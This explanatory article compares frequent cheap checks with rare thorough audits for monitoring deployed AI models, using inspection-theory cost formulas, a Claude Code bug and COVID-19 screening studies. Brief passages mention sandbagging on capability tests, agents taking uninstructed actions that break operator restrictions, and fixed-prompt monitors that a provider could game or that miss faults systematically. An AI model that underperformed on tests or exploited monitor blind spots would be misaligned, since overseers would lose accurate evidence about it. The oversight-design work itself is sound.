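# Frequent cheap checks versus rare thorough audits for monitoring deployed AI models

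## What does it mean to check a deployed model?

An AI model is deployed when it leaves its developer's test environment and starts serving users. Monitoring it means measuring its behaviour from then on, to find out whether it still works as intended and whether it does harm. Developers also test models before release, but under controlled conditions, and a deployed model receives inputs that no test set contained. Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, and the people who respond to alarms can lose patience with them. A company with a fixed budget can buy many quick tests or a few slow, thorough investigations, and the choice affects how long a fault lasts before anyone acts on it. Infectious disease researchers have argued that the frequency of testing can matter more than the sensitivity of the test, and the same may or may not hold for AI models.

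In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, made the underlying Claude model seem forgetful and repetitive to users, although the model itself had not changed. The tool normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that later steps can build on it. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of the bug, the deletion repeated on every turn for the rest of the session. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. Two other changes, on March 4 and April 16, also lowered quality. Each of the three affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. According to Anthropic's *An update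 on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users' reports made it possible to find the faults, and the company fixed the deletion bug on April 10.

### What can change, and what can be wrong from the start

A chatbot user reaches the model through several layers of software. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make after release by layer. At the model layer, the provider can change the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) through further training or through quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save computing power. The system layer holds the system prompt (standing instructions the provider places before the user's text), the classifiers that filter inputs and outputs, the documents the model can retrieve, the tools it can use, and the rules that decide which model handles a request. At the surface layer, a company's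 chatbot and its API (the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model) can behave differently under the same model name.

Much can also change without any action by the provider. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifting prompts, new groups of users, evolving document collections and adversarial use among the factors that can disrupt a system that behaved well at launch. A newly published jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, can make a dormant weakness harmful overnight without any change to the files on the provider's servers.

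An unchanged model name is poor evidence that the model itself is unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the identifier deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the deployed model is the one described in the safety documents. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more worrying result from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Faults are therefore harder for outsiders to notice. A provider knows when it edits a system prompt and only has to find out whether the edit did damage, while a customer or regulator also has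 to infer the edit from the model's outputs.

Some faults are already present when a model is released, so the time they go undetected is counted from that day. The model may have a dangerous capability that testing before release failed to bring out, or a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Comparing the model's behaviour today with its behaviour at launch will not reveal such a fault, because it was already there at launch.

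### Cheap checks and thorough audits

A cheap check is a quick, inexpensive test of a deployed model, often automated, that its operator runs many times a day or on every interaction. Examples include a small classifier that scores each answer for dangerous content and a script that sends the model the same two hundred questions every hour and compares its answers with last week's.

A thorough audit is a slow, expensive investigation that relies on skilled people or extensive tests. It takes place at long intervals or when something triggers it. Specialists in biology or computer security might spend weeks trying to get the most dangerous help a model can give. An outside team might read a company's internal records, interview its staff and rerun its evaluations to check its published safety claims.

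Parts of the literature use "audit" more narrowly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve "frontier AI auditing" for independent third parties who verify a developer's claims with deep access to non-public information. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a function that reports to the developer's board and may be staffed by the developer's employees. Independence matters a great deal for whether anyone should believe an audit's result, but less for how soon the audit could find a fault. That depends on the audit's depth, its length and the gap before the next one, so in-house and outside audits can be grouped together when the question is how soon they find faults.

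Most real arrangements fall somewhere between the two ends. Examples include a developer running a few hundred test tasks overnight before each change to a system prompt, and a board ordering a rapid review, which Gomez and colleagues say takes six to eight weeks and which gives only limited assurance. Where a check falls can also change as models improve. When Anthropic later ran its automated code review on the change behind the March 26 bug, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single bug that the testers already knew about, but the result suggests that cheap checks can become more thorough.

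### Hits, misses and delays

A single check has four possible outcomes, depending on whether a fault exists at that moment and whether the check raises an alarm.

| | A fault is present | No fault is present |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Detection: probability *s*, the sensitivity | False alarm: probability *f*, the false-alarm rate |
| **No alarm** | Miss: probability 1 − *s* | Correct all-clear: probability 1 − *f*, the specificity |

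A check can do well in one column and badly in the other. For example, a check that always raises an alarm has perfect sensitivity but is useless. Neither column gives the probability that a particular alarm is real, because that also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a fault is present at one check in a thousand, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.01. Out of 100,000 checks, the 100 made when a fault is present produce 80 true alarms. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms, so about 7% of all alarms are real.

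A check's sensitivity depends on the kind of fault, so "a check with 90% sensitivity" is shorthand that needs some care. Anthropic spent several weeks testing a new instruction to keep answers short and saw no loss of quality on one set of evaluations, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. A check can also miss the same fault every time it runs. For example, a test that never resumes an idle session will always miss a bug in idle sessions. A check's blind spot is the share of faults it would miss no matter how often it was repeated.

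One source of false alarms is specific to language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* discusses a comparison of successive GPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. They also repeated questions to unchanged versions and found that the answers differed in 2.8% of cases for one model and 7.0% for another. An alarm triggered by any difference would therefore go off constantly. Raising the threshold lowers *f*, but it also lowers *s* for small changes.

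The remaining terms concern time. Onset is the moment a fault begins. The interval, *T*, is the time between one check and the next, and the turnaround time, *L*, is the time from running a check to having a result someone can act on. Detection delay is the time from onset to a usable alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* applies a compact statistical notation for this to deployed models. Let *Z*ₜ be whatever the operator measures at time *t*, such as the share of answers a classifier flags in that hour. The measurements follow one probability distribution, *F*₀, before an unknown change time κ, and another, *F*₁, after it. A monitoring procedure is a rule that turns the measurements into an alarm time, τ. If τ comes before κ, the alarm is false. Otherwise, the detection delay is τ − κ + *L*.

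Suppose a fault begins at noon on Monday, and the operator runs a check every midnight and gets the results six hours later. Monday night's check misses the fault, and Tuesday night's catches it. The operator learns of the fault 42 hours after it began: 12 hours waiting for the first check, 24 more because that check missed it, and 6 waiting for results. More frequent checks, more sensitive checks and faster results each shorten a different part of that delay.

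Detection delay is harder to measure in real cases. The Claude Code bug began on March 26 and was fixed fifteen days later, so detecting it took at most that long. It is less clear when Anthropic first had a usable alarm, because it had been investigating complaints since early March, before this bug existed, and at first could not easily tell them from normal variation in user feedback. It then took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Users were in effect checking the product very frequently, but their complaints were slow to produce a diagnosis.

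### Three aims of checking

People check deployed models for at least three reasons, and a check that works well for one may be nearly useless for another.

One aim is to detect change, which requires comparing the model with a baseline but not judging what is harmful. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers should have to update their documentation when a model's "behavioral fingerprint", a statistical profile of its answers to a large fixed set of prompts, drifts past a calibrated threshold. They acknowledge that a provider could tune its model to keep its answers to those prompts steady while its behaviour drifts elsewhere. Improvements also trigger alarms, so somebody still has to decide whether each alarm matters.

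Catching individual harmful interactions is a different task from detecting changes in a model's behaviour. A model that gives dangerous advice to a suicidal user has done harm even if it behaves exactly as it did at launch. The unit to check is a single response or conversation, and coverage matters more than it does for detecting change. Reading a random 1% of conversations can give a good estimate of how often harm occurs, but it leaves about 99% of the harmful conversations unread. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes a detector for this task, which scores each response for risk factors for psychological harm. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can run on models whose weights are secret. The scores describe the model's behaviour, and only a separate long-term study could establish whether they predict harm to users.

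AI agents are models that carry out actions with software tools, so checks on them need to catch actions instead of messages. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's restrictions. The guidance treats validating and securing the monitors as a separate practice from monitoring.

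The third aim is to find out what a model can do, or would do in circumstances that have not yet come up. Ordinary traffic may never elicit a dangerous capability, in which case a classifier that reads every conversation would find no sign of it. An operator could know precisely how well its classifier catches abusive messages without knowing whether the model could help someone break into a power station. The investigator therefore has to create circumstances that would reveal the capability. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to use methods strong enough to bring out a model's true capabilities and to watch for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of this kind as the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date.

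### The open question of cadence

How often to do any of this is unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what practitioners say they do not know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. A team at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 the team held three online workshops, one for federal agencies (33 people), one for outside experts (26) and one for NIST's AI Consortium (157). The document gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216. The team then expanded the literature to 87 papers, with a cutoff in June 2025, through participants' suggestions, further searches and the papers' own citations. Two reviewers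 sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team coded excerpts from the papers in the same way.

The six resulting categories of monitoring cover whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects are. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The document is best read as a catalogue of what informed people found difficult in 2025. It does not measure how common each difficulty is or try to resolve any of them.

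Participants asked how often to re-evaluate a model and whether the calendar, events or both should set the schedule. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" From the literature, Rao and colleagues add Berglund's questions about what should trigger a re-evaluation and when to stop re-evaluating, for example once a developer has withdrawn a model or more powerful ones are in use. In a question close to the budget question, another participant asked where the "Goldilocks" point lies between automated testing and human red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

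Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit. The document's definition makes the two hard to separate, because it counts any measurement of a system in operation as monitoring, continuous or not, which would include an auditor's tests of a live model. The definition of an audit in Brundage and colleagues helps somewhat. They describe a qualified party systematically examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in order to give assurance about them. On that reading, an audit yields a judgement that somebody vouches for, whereas monitoring yields measurements. The two still overlap, because an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring between the deep assessments to flag when a conclusion no longer holds.

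NIST's *New Report*, which announced the document, highlighted five questions, including the cadence question and the audit question. NIST's later publications lean towards continuous monitoring but don't settle the matter. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating for AI systems. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection as future work ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI). Nobody can run a six-week investigation continuously, so a preference for continuous monitoring doesn't determine how much of the budget to keep for audits.

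Brundage and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, checking each thing about as often as it changes. Governance would get a periodic deep assessment, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and automated monitoring would track the API's behaviour continuously. They also take into account the size of the risk and the degree of uncertainty. A fault present at release does not change, so risk and uncertainty have to be the main guides to how often to look for it. A sensible interval depends on how much harm the fault does each day and the resources each search takes.

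## How do frequency, sensitivity and turnaround trade off?

A short calculation can turn those quantities into an interval between checks. The calculation below is original and uses invented prices, but reliability engineers worked out most of its parts between the 1950s and the 1990s for equipment such as standby generators and stored missiles. It compares two ways of checking a deployed model. An audit costs $50,000, has a 0.95 probability of catching a fault that is present, and takes 14 days to produce results. A cheap check costs $100, has a 0.2 probability of catching the fault, and produces results almost immediately.

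### Expected delay

Suppose an operator checks a model every *T* days, and a fault begins at a random moment between two checks. On average the fault waits half an interval for the next check, which catches it with probability *s*. If that check misses, the fault lasts another whole interval. Assume that every check has the same chance of success, whatever happened at earlier ones. One check is then enough with probability *s*, it takes exactly two with probability (1 − *s*)*s*, exactly three with probability (1 − *s*)²*s*, and so on. The average works out at 1/*s* checks. All but the last of them are misses, and each miss adds *T* days. With the initial half-interval and the turnaround time included,

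expected delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*s* − 1) + *L* = *T*(1/*s* − 1/2) + *L*.

A fault survives an average of *k* = 1/*s* − 1/2 intervals. The value of *k* is 0.5 for a perfect check, 0.55 for the audit and 4.5 for the cheap check.

For a weak check, 1/*s* is much larger than 1/2, so the delay before turnaround is close to *T*/*s*. If sensitivity halves, the operator can therefore make up for nearly all of the added delay by halving the interval. A strong check needs a larger increase in frequency to offset the same proportional loss. If sensitivity drops from perfect to 50%, *k* triples from 0.5 to 1.5, so the operator would have to check three times as often to keep the delay the same.

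### What $200,000 a year buys

A budget of $200,000 a year pays for four audits, 91 days apart, or for 2,000 cheap checks, one every 4.4 hours. With audits, the mean delay in detecting a problem is about 64 days: 45.6 days waiting for the next audit, 4.8 days because audits occasionally miss the problem, and 14 days of turnaround. With cheap checks, the mean delay is 4.5 intervals of 4.4 hours, or about 0.8 days.

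Even if several cheap checks miss a fault, later ones are likely to catch it before an audit could. The chance that *n* cheap checks in a row all miss it is 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 10% after 11 checks (two days) and below 1% after 21 (just under four days). An audit would take at least 14 days to find the fault, even if it began an hour after the fault did.

In general, a budget of *B* dollars a day buys one check every *c*/*B* days, where *c* is the price of a check, so the mean delay is *ck*/*B* + *L*. If two kinds of check have the same turnaround time, the one with the smaller product *c*·*k* finds faults sooner, whatever the budget. The product is about 27,600 for the audit and 450 for the cheap check, a ratio of 61. At equal turnaround, the cheap check would still match the audit if its sensitivity were only 0.0036, or one detection in about 277 attempts, or if it kept its sensitivity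 of 0.2 and cost $6,140 a run.

However, a low price alone does not make a check better. A check with half the price and half the sensitivity of another has a slightly larger *c*·*k*, so it is slightly worse. Cheap checks are better in this example because the price falls 500-fold while the sensitivity falls less than fivefold. Whether real checks of AI models have a similar advantage depends on their sensitivity, which has to be measured.

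### The cheapest interval

The budget itself may be too large or too small. To find out, the operator needs the onset rate, λ, and the harm rate, *h*. Checks cost *c*/*T* a day. Faults begin at a rate of λ a day, each lasts *kT* + *L* days on average, and each does *h* dollars of harm a day, so

daily cost = *c*/*T* + λ*h*(*kT* + *L*).

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives −*c*/*T*² + λ*hk* = 0, so the best interval is

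*T*\* = √(*c*/(λ*hk*)).

At that interval the operator spends exactly as much on checks as the faults cost while they wait for detection. Each of these comes to √(*c*λ*hk*) a day, which makes the minimum cost

2√(*c*λ*hk*) + λ*hL*.

If four faults begin each year and each does $20,000 of harm a day, the best interval is about 20 days for audits and 7.6 hours for cheap checks.

| | Audits on $200,000 a year | Cheap checks on $200,000 a year | Audits at their best interval | Cheap checks at their best interval |
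|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interval** | 91 days | 4.4 hours | 20 days | 7.6 hours |
| **Mean delay** | 64 days | 0.8 days | 25 days | 1.4 days |
| **Yearly spending on checks** | $200,000 | $200,000 | $898,000 | $115,000 |
| **Yearly harm** | $5.15 million | $66,000 | $2.02 million | $115,000 |
| **Yearly total** | $5.35 million | $266,000 | $2.92 million | $229,000 |

An operator who used only audits should spend more than four times the $200,000 budget. With only cheap checks, the same operator should spend just $115,000, because each further dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. The remaining $85,000 would pay for one audit a year.

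Turnaround time adds a delay that more frequent checks cannot shorten, so it does not appear in the formula for the best interval. However often the operator audits, fourteen days of harm from each of four faults costs $1.12 million a year, nearly five times the total cost of the cheap checks. Delivering the audit report one day sooner would save $80,000 a year, almost as much as raising the audit's sensitivity from 0.95 to 1, which would save about $88,000.

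### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes one input for both kinds of check, which then run at their new best intervals.

| Change | Audit: best interval | Audit: yearly cost | Cheap check: best interval | Cheap check: yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20 days | $2.92 million | 7.6 hours | $229,000 |
| **Onset rate or harm rate four times higher** | 10 days | $8.07 million | 3.8 hours | $459,000 |
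| **Onset rate or harm rate four times lower** | 41 days | $1.18 million | 15.3 hours | $115,000 |
| **Price per check four times higher** | 41 days | $4.71 million | 15.3 hours | $459,000 |
| **Sensitivity halved** | 12 days | $4.18 million | 5.3 hours | $333,000 |
| **Turnaround seven days longer** | 20 days | $3.48 million | 7.6 hours | $789,000 |

The onset rate and the harm rate matter only through their product, so sixteen mild faults a year call for the same interval as four faults that each do four times as much harm. The cost of checking and waiting grows with the square root of price, onset rate and harm rate, while the cost of turnaround grows in direct proportion to turnaround time and harm. If harm per day quadruples, the cost of checking and waiting doubles and the cost of turnaround quadruples. Once a fault does more than about $51,000 of harm a day, the audit's two-week turnaround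 costs more than everything else in its column combined. Slow turnaround also undermines the cheap check more than any other input does, so running the check three times a day is poor value if its results sit in a queue for a week.

At the higher rates, the best interval between audits is shorter than the 14 days an audit takes. To start one audit before the last had finished, the operator would need a second team, which the $50,000 price may not cover.

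An operator can get the interval somewhat wrong without losing much. An interval twice or half the best one raises the cost of checking and waiting by 25%, and an operator would have to misjudge λ*h* by a factor of four to make an error that large. This tolerance helps when the onset rate is little more than a guess.

A fault that does damage only when somebody exploits it still has an average harm rate. Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, considers a similar case, fire-fighting equipment, whose failure does no harm until there is a fire. If an emergency without working equipment costs *C* and emergencies arrive every *A* days on average, the failure costs about *C*/*A* a day, provided that the inspection interval is short compared with *A*. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that leads to a $1 million loss once every 50 days has a harm rate of $20,000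 a day.

### Where the formulas come from

The theory began with systems that give no sign of having failed. Munford traces it to Savage, who in 1956 studied how often to inspect emergency equipment, and to Barlow and Hunter, who in 1960 weighed a fixed cost per inspection (*c* in the model above) against a loss for each unit of time between failure and detection (*h*). In *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, written for the RAND Corporation, Kamins (1960) looked for the interval that gave defence systems the most readiness for their cost, and compared checks at that interval with continuous monitoring.

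In 1963 Barlow, Hunter and Proschan gave a procedure for calculating the sequence of checking times with the lowest expected cost, for perfect, instantaneous checks and a large class of failure patterns. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* sets out the steps. One starts with a trial date for the first check, at which the expected harm up to that date equals the price of a check. Each later interval is the probability of failure during the previous interval, divided by the chance of failure per day at the end of that interval, minus *c*/*h*, the price of a check measured in days of harm (2.5 days for the audit and about seven minutes for the cheap check). If the intervals begin to lengthen, one repeats the calculation with an earlier first check. If an interval comes out negative, one repeats it with a later first check.

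This was laborious before computers became powerful, and Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, simplified it by assuming that checks are frequent enough to treat as a continuous density, *n*(*t*) checks per day at time *t*. Checks then cost *c*·*n* a day. A fault goes undetected for half an interval on average, or 1/(2*n*) days, so the expected harm is λ*h*/(2*n*) a day. The density that minimises the sum of the two is √(λ*h*/(2*c*)), which the operator can calculate separately for each moment if λ changes over time. With a constant failure rate, the interval is √(2*c*/(λ*h*)), the same as *T*\* for a perfect check. *Inspection Policies* notes that the formula for how often a shop should reorder stock has the same form, with a fixed cost per order replacing the cost of a check and the cost of holding stock replacing harm.

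Allowing for misses changes only one factor in this result. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in a paper also called *Inspection policies*, extended the density method to checks that detect a failure with probability *s*. Their formula contains the factor (2 − *s*)/(2*s*), which equals *k*. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (Parmigiani, 1996) gives an exact solution, for any pattern of failures, when tests can miss a failure and take time to carry out. It uses dynamic programming, which works out the best decision at each point given the best decisions that can follow it.

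An exact solution matters most when checks are too rare for a smooth density to describe them well. For a perfect $50,000 audit in the worked example, the square-root formula gives an interval of 21.4 days, which costs nearly the same as the intervals from two exact equations in *Inspection Policies*. The equation for minimising the cost up to the first detection gives 20.6 days. The equation for minimising the long-run cost per day, when no new fault can begin until someone has fixed the last one, gives 23.2 days.

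Research on supercomputers also supports the *c*·*k* rule. Supercomputers suffer silent errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it. In *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors*, Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2016) studied which imperfect detectors to run between the points at which a machine thoroughly verifies its work and saves it. They found that the most useful detector is the one with the highest ratio of *s*/(2 − *s*) to *c*. Since *s*/(2 − *s*) equals 1/(2*k*), this is the detector with the smallest *c*·*k*. Finding the optimal combination of several detector types is computationally intractable in general, but using only the type with the best ratio came close to the optimum in their simulations. The result applies to detectors that raise no false alarms and run in cycles that end with a guaranteed check.

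### When the interval should change over time

The best interval between checks is essentially constant if faults are equally likely to begin on any day, but it gets shorter over time for a machine that wears out. *Inspection Policies* gives an example in which the failure rate rises steadily and a check costs as much as ten units of undetected failure time. The best schedule puts the first check at time 206, the second 102 units later and the third 85 units after that. The gap shrinks to about 47 units by the fourteenth check.

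Software doesn't wear out in the same way, but its onset rate may jump when somebody changes it. By Keller's result, the frequency of checks should be proportional to the square root of the onset rate. If faults are nine times as likely to begin in the week after a release, the operator should check three times as often that week. In the worked example, the cheap check would then run every two and a half hours. Similarly, if a service has a quarter of its usual traffic at night, and so perhaps a quarter of the harm per hour, the operator should check about half as often then.

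Knowing when a fault starts helps audits more than it helps cheap checks. If a fault enters with a release and the operator audits the model that day, there is no initial wait. The audit's mean delay falls from 64 days to 19, of which 14 are turnaround and an average of 4.8 come from misses. The cheap check's delay falls only from 0.8 days to 0.7. Auditing at each release is therefore much better than auditing on fixed dates if most faults arrive with releases, but it has no advantage for faults that begin between releases.

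When routine checks can miss failures, an operator who has just confirmed that a system works can wait slightly longer before the first check than between later ones, because an all-clear from a routine check leaves some doubt. In an example from Kaio and Osaki, checks miss a tenth of failures and never raise false alarms. The best schedule has the first check after 15.1 units of time and later checks every 13.4. The square-root formula gives a constant interval of 14.3.

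Refinements of this sort seldom save much money. When Kaio and Osaki compared the optimal schedule of Barlow and colleagues with three simpler approximations, the most expensive cost less than half a percent more than the optimum. A bigger difficulty is that the operator may not know the onset rate. Munford describes a 1961 schedule by Derman that minimises the worst possible expected cost over every failure pattern within a fixed lifetime and allows for checks that miss failures. Keller also gives a solution of this kind. These schedules suit an operator that can limit how long a model stays in service but has no record of past faults.

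### How far the assumptions hold

The delay and cost formulas assume that onsets are rare, that harm is proportional to time, that misses are independent and that checks never raise false alarms. The last assumption is false for most AI monitors. At a false-alarm rate of just 1%, 2,000 checks a year would produce about 20 false alarms, and the cost formula leaves them out.

Faults seldom overlap when onsets are rare. With four onsets a year and a delay of 64 days, a system relying on quarterly audits would have an average of 0.7 undetected faults, so overlaps would be common. The formulas still hold if the harms of overlapping faults add up. If no new fault can begin until the last one has gone, the system is faulty roughly 40% of the time and the yearly harm is about $3 million, compared with $5.15 million in the table. The correction for cheap checks is negligible because faults last less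 than a day under them. Audits remain much more expensive, but by a smaller margin than in the simple model.

It is reasonable to assume that harm grows in proportion to time when a model gives slightly worse answers to everyone, but the assumption fits poorly when a fault does all its damage at once. If a faulty agent can wreck a database within an hour of the fault starting, a check that runs every 4.4 hours with a sensitivity of 0.2 has less than a 5% chance of catching the fault in time. The operator would need to check each action before it takes effect.

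The cost of a fault may also depend on when the operator last knew that the system was sound. Munford proposes a cost model for factories that have to scrap or rework everything produced since the last good inspection, because nobody knows when the failure began. An AI company might similarly have to review every answer since the last clean check. With perfect checks, this doubles the average work per fault, from half an interval's output to a whole interval's. In the worked example, the extra work shortens the best audit interval from 20 days to 15 and hardly changes the interval for cheap checks. But if a check misses 80% of faults, one clean result is weak evidence that the system was sound. The operator would have to go back 14 checks, or about four and a half days, before the chance that the fault had escaped all of them fell below 5%.

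Faults can also become apparent without any check. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* studies systems that fail silently and then show symptoms after a random time. For an AI model, user complaints are such symptoms. Suppose they reveal a fault 15 days after onset, the longest that detection can have taken for the Claude Code bug. A quarterly audit with a 14-day turnaround would find the fault first only if it began within a day after onset, which has a chance of about 1%. The cheap check would have run about 80 times in those 15 days.

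It can be cheaper not to check at all, and *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* develops a rule for deciding when. In the worked example, running audits at the best interval costs as much as leaving every fault alone for 36 days, compared with 2.9 days for cheap checks. If users reliably complain within two weeks, audits are a waste of money for this purpose, but cheap checks are still worth paying for. Complaints don't help with faults that users cannot see, such as a dormant dangerous capability.

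The assumption that most favours cheap checks is that their misses are independent. On the $200,000 budget, about 76 cheap checks would run in the 14 days that an audit takes to report. If their misses were independent, the chance that a fault escaped all of them would be about one in 23 million. A real monitor is unlikely to be that reliable, because a check can miss the same kind of fault every time it runs. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that they have to rely on the same assumption, and they partly defend it. Their detectors look for an error's effects on the data, and as the calculation continues, an error either fades or spreads, so a later check examines different data. A monitor that samples fresh conversations each hour has a similar advantage over a script that repeats the same questions.

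Meta has tested the trade-off on the computers that run its services, including its AI models. Some processors occasionally return a wrong result without leaving any trace in the system's logs. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) puts the rate at about one device in a thousand. Repeating a test often doesn't help if the test never triggers the fault. The paper gives the example of a processor that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly but gets 10 for 3 times 4, which would always pass a test that only tries 3 times 5. Faults can also begin long after installation. In one experiment, a device that ran the same computation once a day started to fail after six months, so a single thorough test on arrival would have missed the fault.

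Meta therefore uses two kinds of test. The thorough tests take minutes and run while a machine is already out of service for maintenance. This adds little overhead, but it means the tests can run only when maintenance is due. According to Meta (2025), they take 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines, which may be too slow for some faults. The light tests take milliseconds to seconds, run alongside live work and cover all the machines in days, but engineers had to give up some fault coverage to make them light enough. Meta (2022) reported that within 15 days the light tests could find 70% of the corruptions that the thorough tests might take about six months to find. Only the thorough tests could detect the other 30%, and Meta recommends running both.

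## What has medical surveillance testing shown?

In 2020, schools, employers and governments had to decide how to find people who were carrying the COVID-19 virus without knowing it. The standard laboratory test, PCR, copies the virus's genetic material until even a trace can be measured. It was expensive, and results usually took one or two days. Rapid antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins, were cheaper and gave results within minutes, but they needed far more virus in the sample to detect an infection. This lower sensitivity held back their adoption. In *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*, Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021) argued that for screening, the routine testing of people without symptoms, sensitivity matters less than how often people are tested and how quickly they get results.

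### The COVID-19 screening model

Larremore and colleagues first simulated the amount of virus in one infected person. The simulated viral load reaches 1,000 copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre about three days after exposure. It then grows exponentially and peaks within about three more days, at between ten million and a hundred billion copies. It declines more slowly, falling below a million copies four to nine days after the peak, or later in people who develop symptoms. Laboratories find little or no infectious virus in samples below that level, so a simulated person is infectious only above it. Infectiousness rises with the logarithm of the load.

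The two tests differ in their detection limit, the smallest viral load a test can find. The limit is 10³ copies per millilitre for PCR and 10⁵ for the rapid tests. In the model, a test detects every infection with a viral load above its limit and none below it.

The virus multiplies a hundredfold quickly early in an infection, so PCR's greater sensitivity gives it only a short lead over the rapid test. If the viral load climbs from 10³ to a peak of 10⁹ in two days, which is near the middle of the model's range, it grows tenfold every eight hours. PCR then turns positive only 16 hours before the rapid test, and the rapid test still turns positive eight hours before the person becomes infectious. Larremore and colleagues estimate the gap between the tests at around a day, based on influenza and on ferrets infected with the COVID-19 virus, and acknowledge that nobody had yet established it for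 COVID-19 itself. PCR has a longer advantage during recovery, about four days if the load takes six and a half days to fall from its peak to 10⁶. By then the person is no longer infectious, so isolating them protects nobody.

The study then applied different testing schedules to 10,000 simulated infections. It assumed that 35% of people would isolate themselves because of symptoms, within three days of their peak viral load, and that the rest would carry on as normal unless they tested positive. Testing everyone weekly removed 62 to 66% of all infectiousness, compared with no screening and no self-isolation. Testing every 14 days removed 45 to 47%. Each range covers both tests, so using the less sensitive test shrank the reduction by about four percentage points at most, while halving the frequency shrank it by about eighteen. A weekly rapid test therefore prevented more infectiousness than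 a fortnightly PCR test.

Slow results reduced the benefit of testing much more than a higher detection limit did. In one example from the paper, a person takes a test two days after the peak, when 35% of their infectiousness has already passed. An immediate result prevents the other 65% if the person isolates. If the laboratory takes two days, another 34% passes while the person waits, and isolation prevents only 31%. By the earlier delay formula, even a perfect weekly test leaves an average delay of three and a half days, and most people in the model are infectious for little more than a week.

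Larremore and colleagues then put the same infections into two epidemic models. One represented a community of 20,000 people who all mix with each other, like a large university, with about one infection a day arriving from outside. The other represented New York City, with 8.4 million simulated people, realistic households, contact between age groups and 100 initial infections. In both, testing frequency mattered most and the better test helped slightly. In example runs of the first model, the number of people infected at once reached the thousands without screening, the hundreds with weekly tests of either kind, and at most the tens with a rapid test every three days.

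These differences are so large because an epidemic shrinks only when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In the example runs, that number would be 2.5 without screening, so the tests have to prevent more than 60% of transmission. Weekly tests come close to that, and fortnightly tests fall well short.

Frequent rapid tests also worked under less favourable conditions. In another simulation, screening began only once 4% of the population had the virus, a tenth of positive samples tested negative because of poor collection, and a quarter or half of the population did not take part. Other precautions had already reduced transmission to 1.5 new infections per case. Testing 75% of people every three days with rapid tests reduced total infections by 88%. The main results also held when the researchers changed how infectiousness depends on viral load, or how many people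 have noticeable symptoms. The researchers are less sure of their viral-load curve, particularly before the peak. They also assumed that people refuse tests independently, although refusals cluster in particular places and social groups.

### How much sensitivity can a programme give up?

Other simulations also found that testing frequency is important, but they differ on how much a test's low sensitivity matters. Forde and Ciupe (2021), in *Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency*, examined two advantages of antigen tests separately: fast results and low cost. They first simulated using each test on 10% of the population per day. After half a year, 55.4% of people had been infected with a PCR test that took five days to return results, compared with 47% with an antigen test that took half a day. With an even less sensitive paper-strip test, 58.3% had been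 infected, slightly more than with PCR, although results took only two or three hours. PCR led to fewer infections than the antigen test if its results came back within three days.

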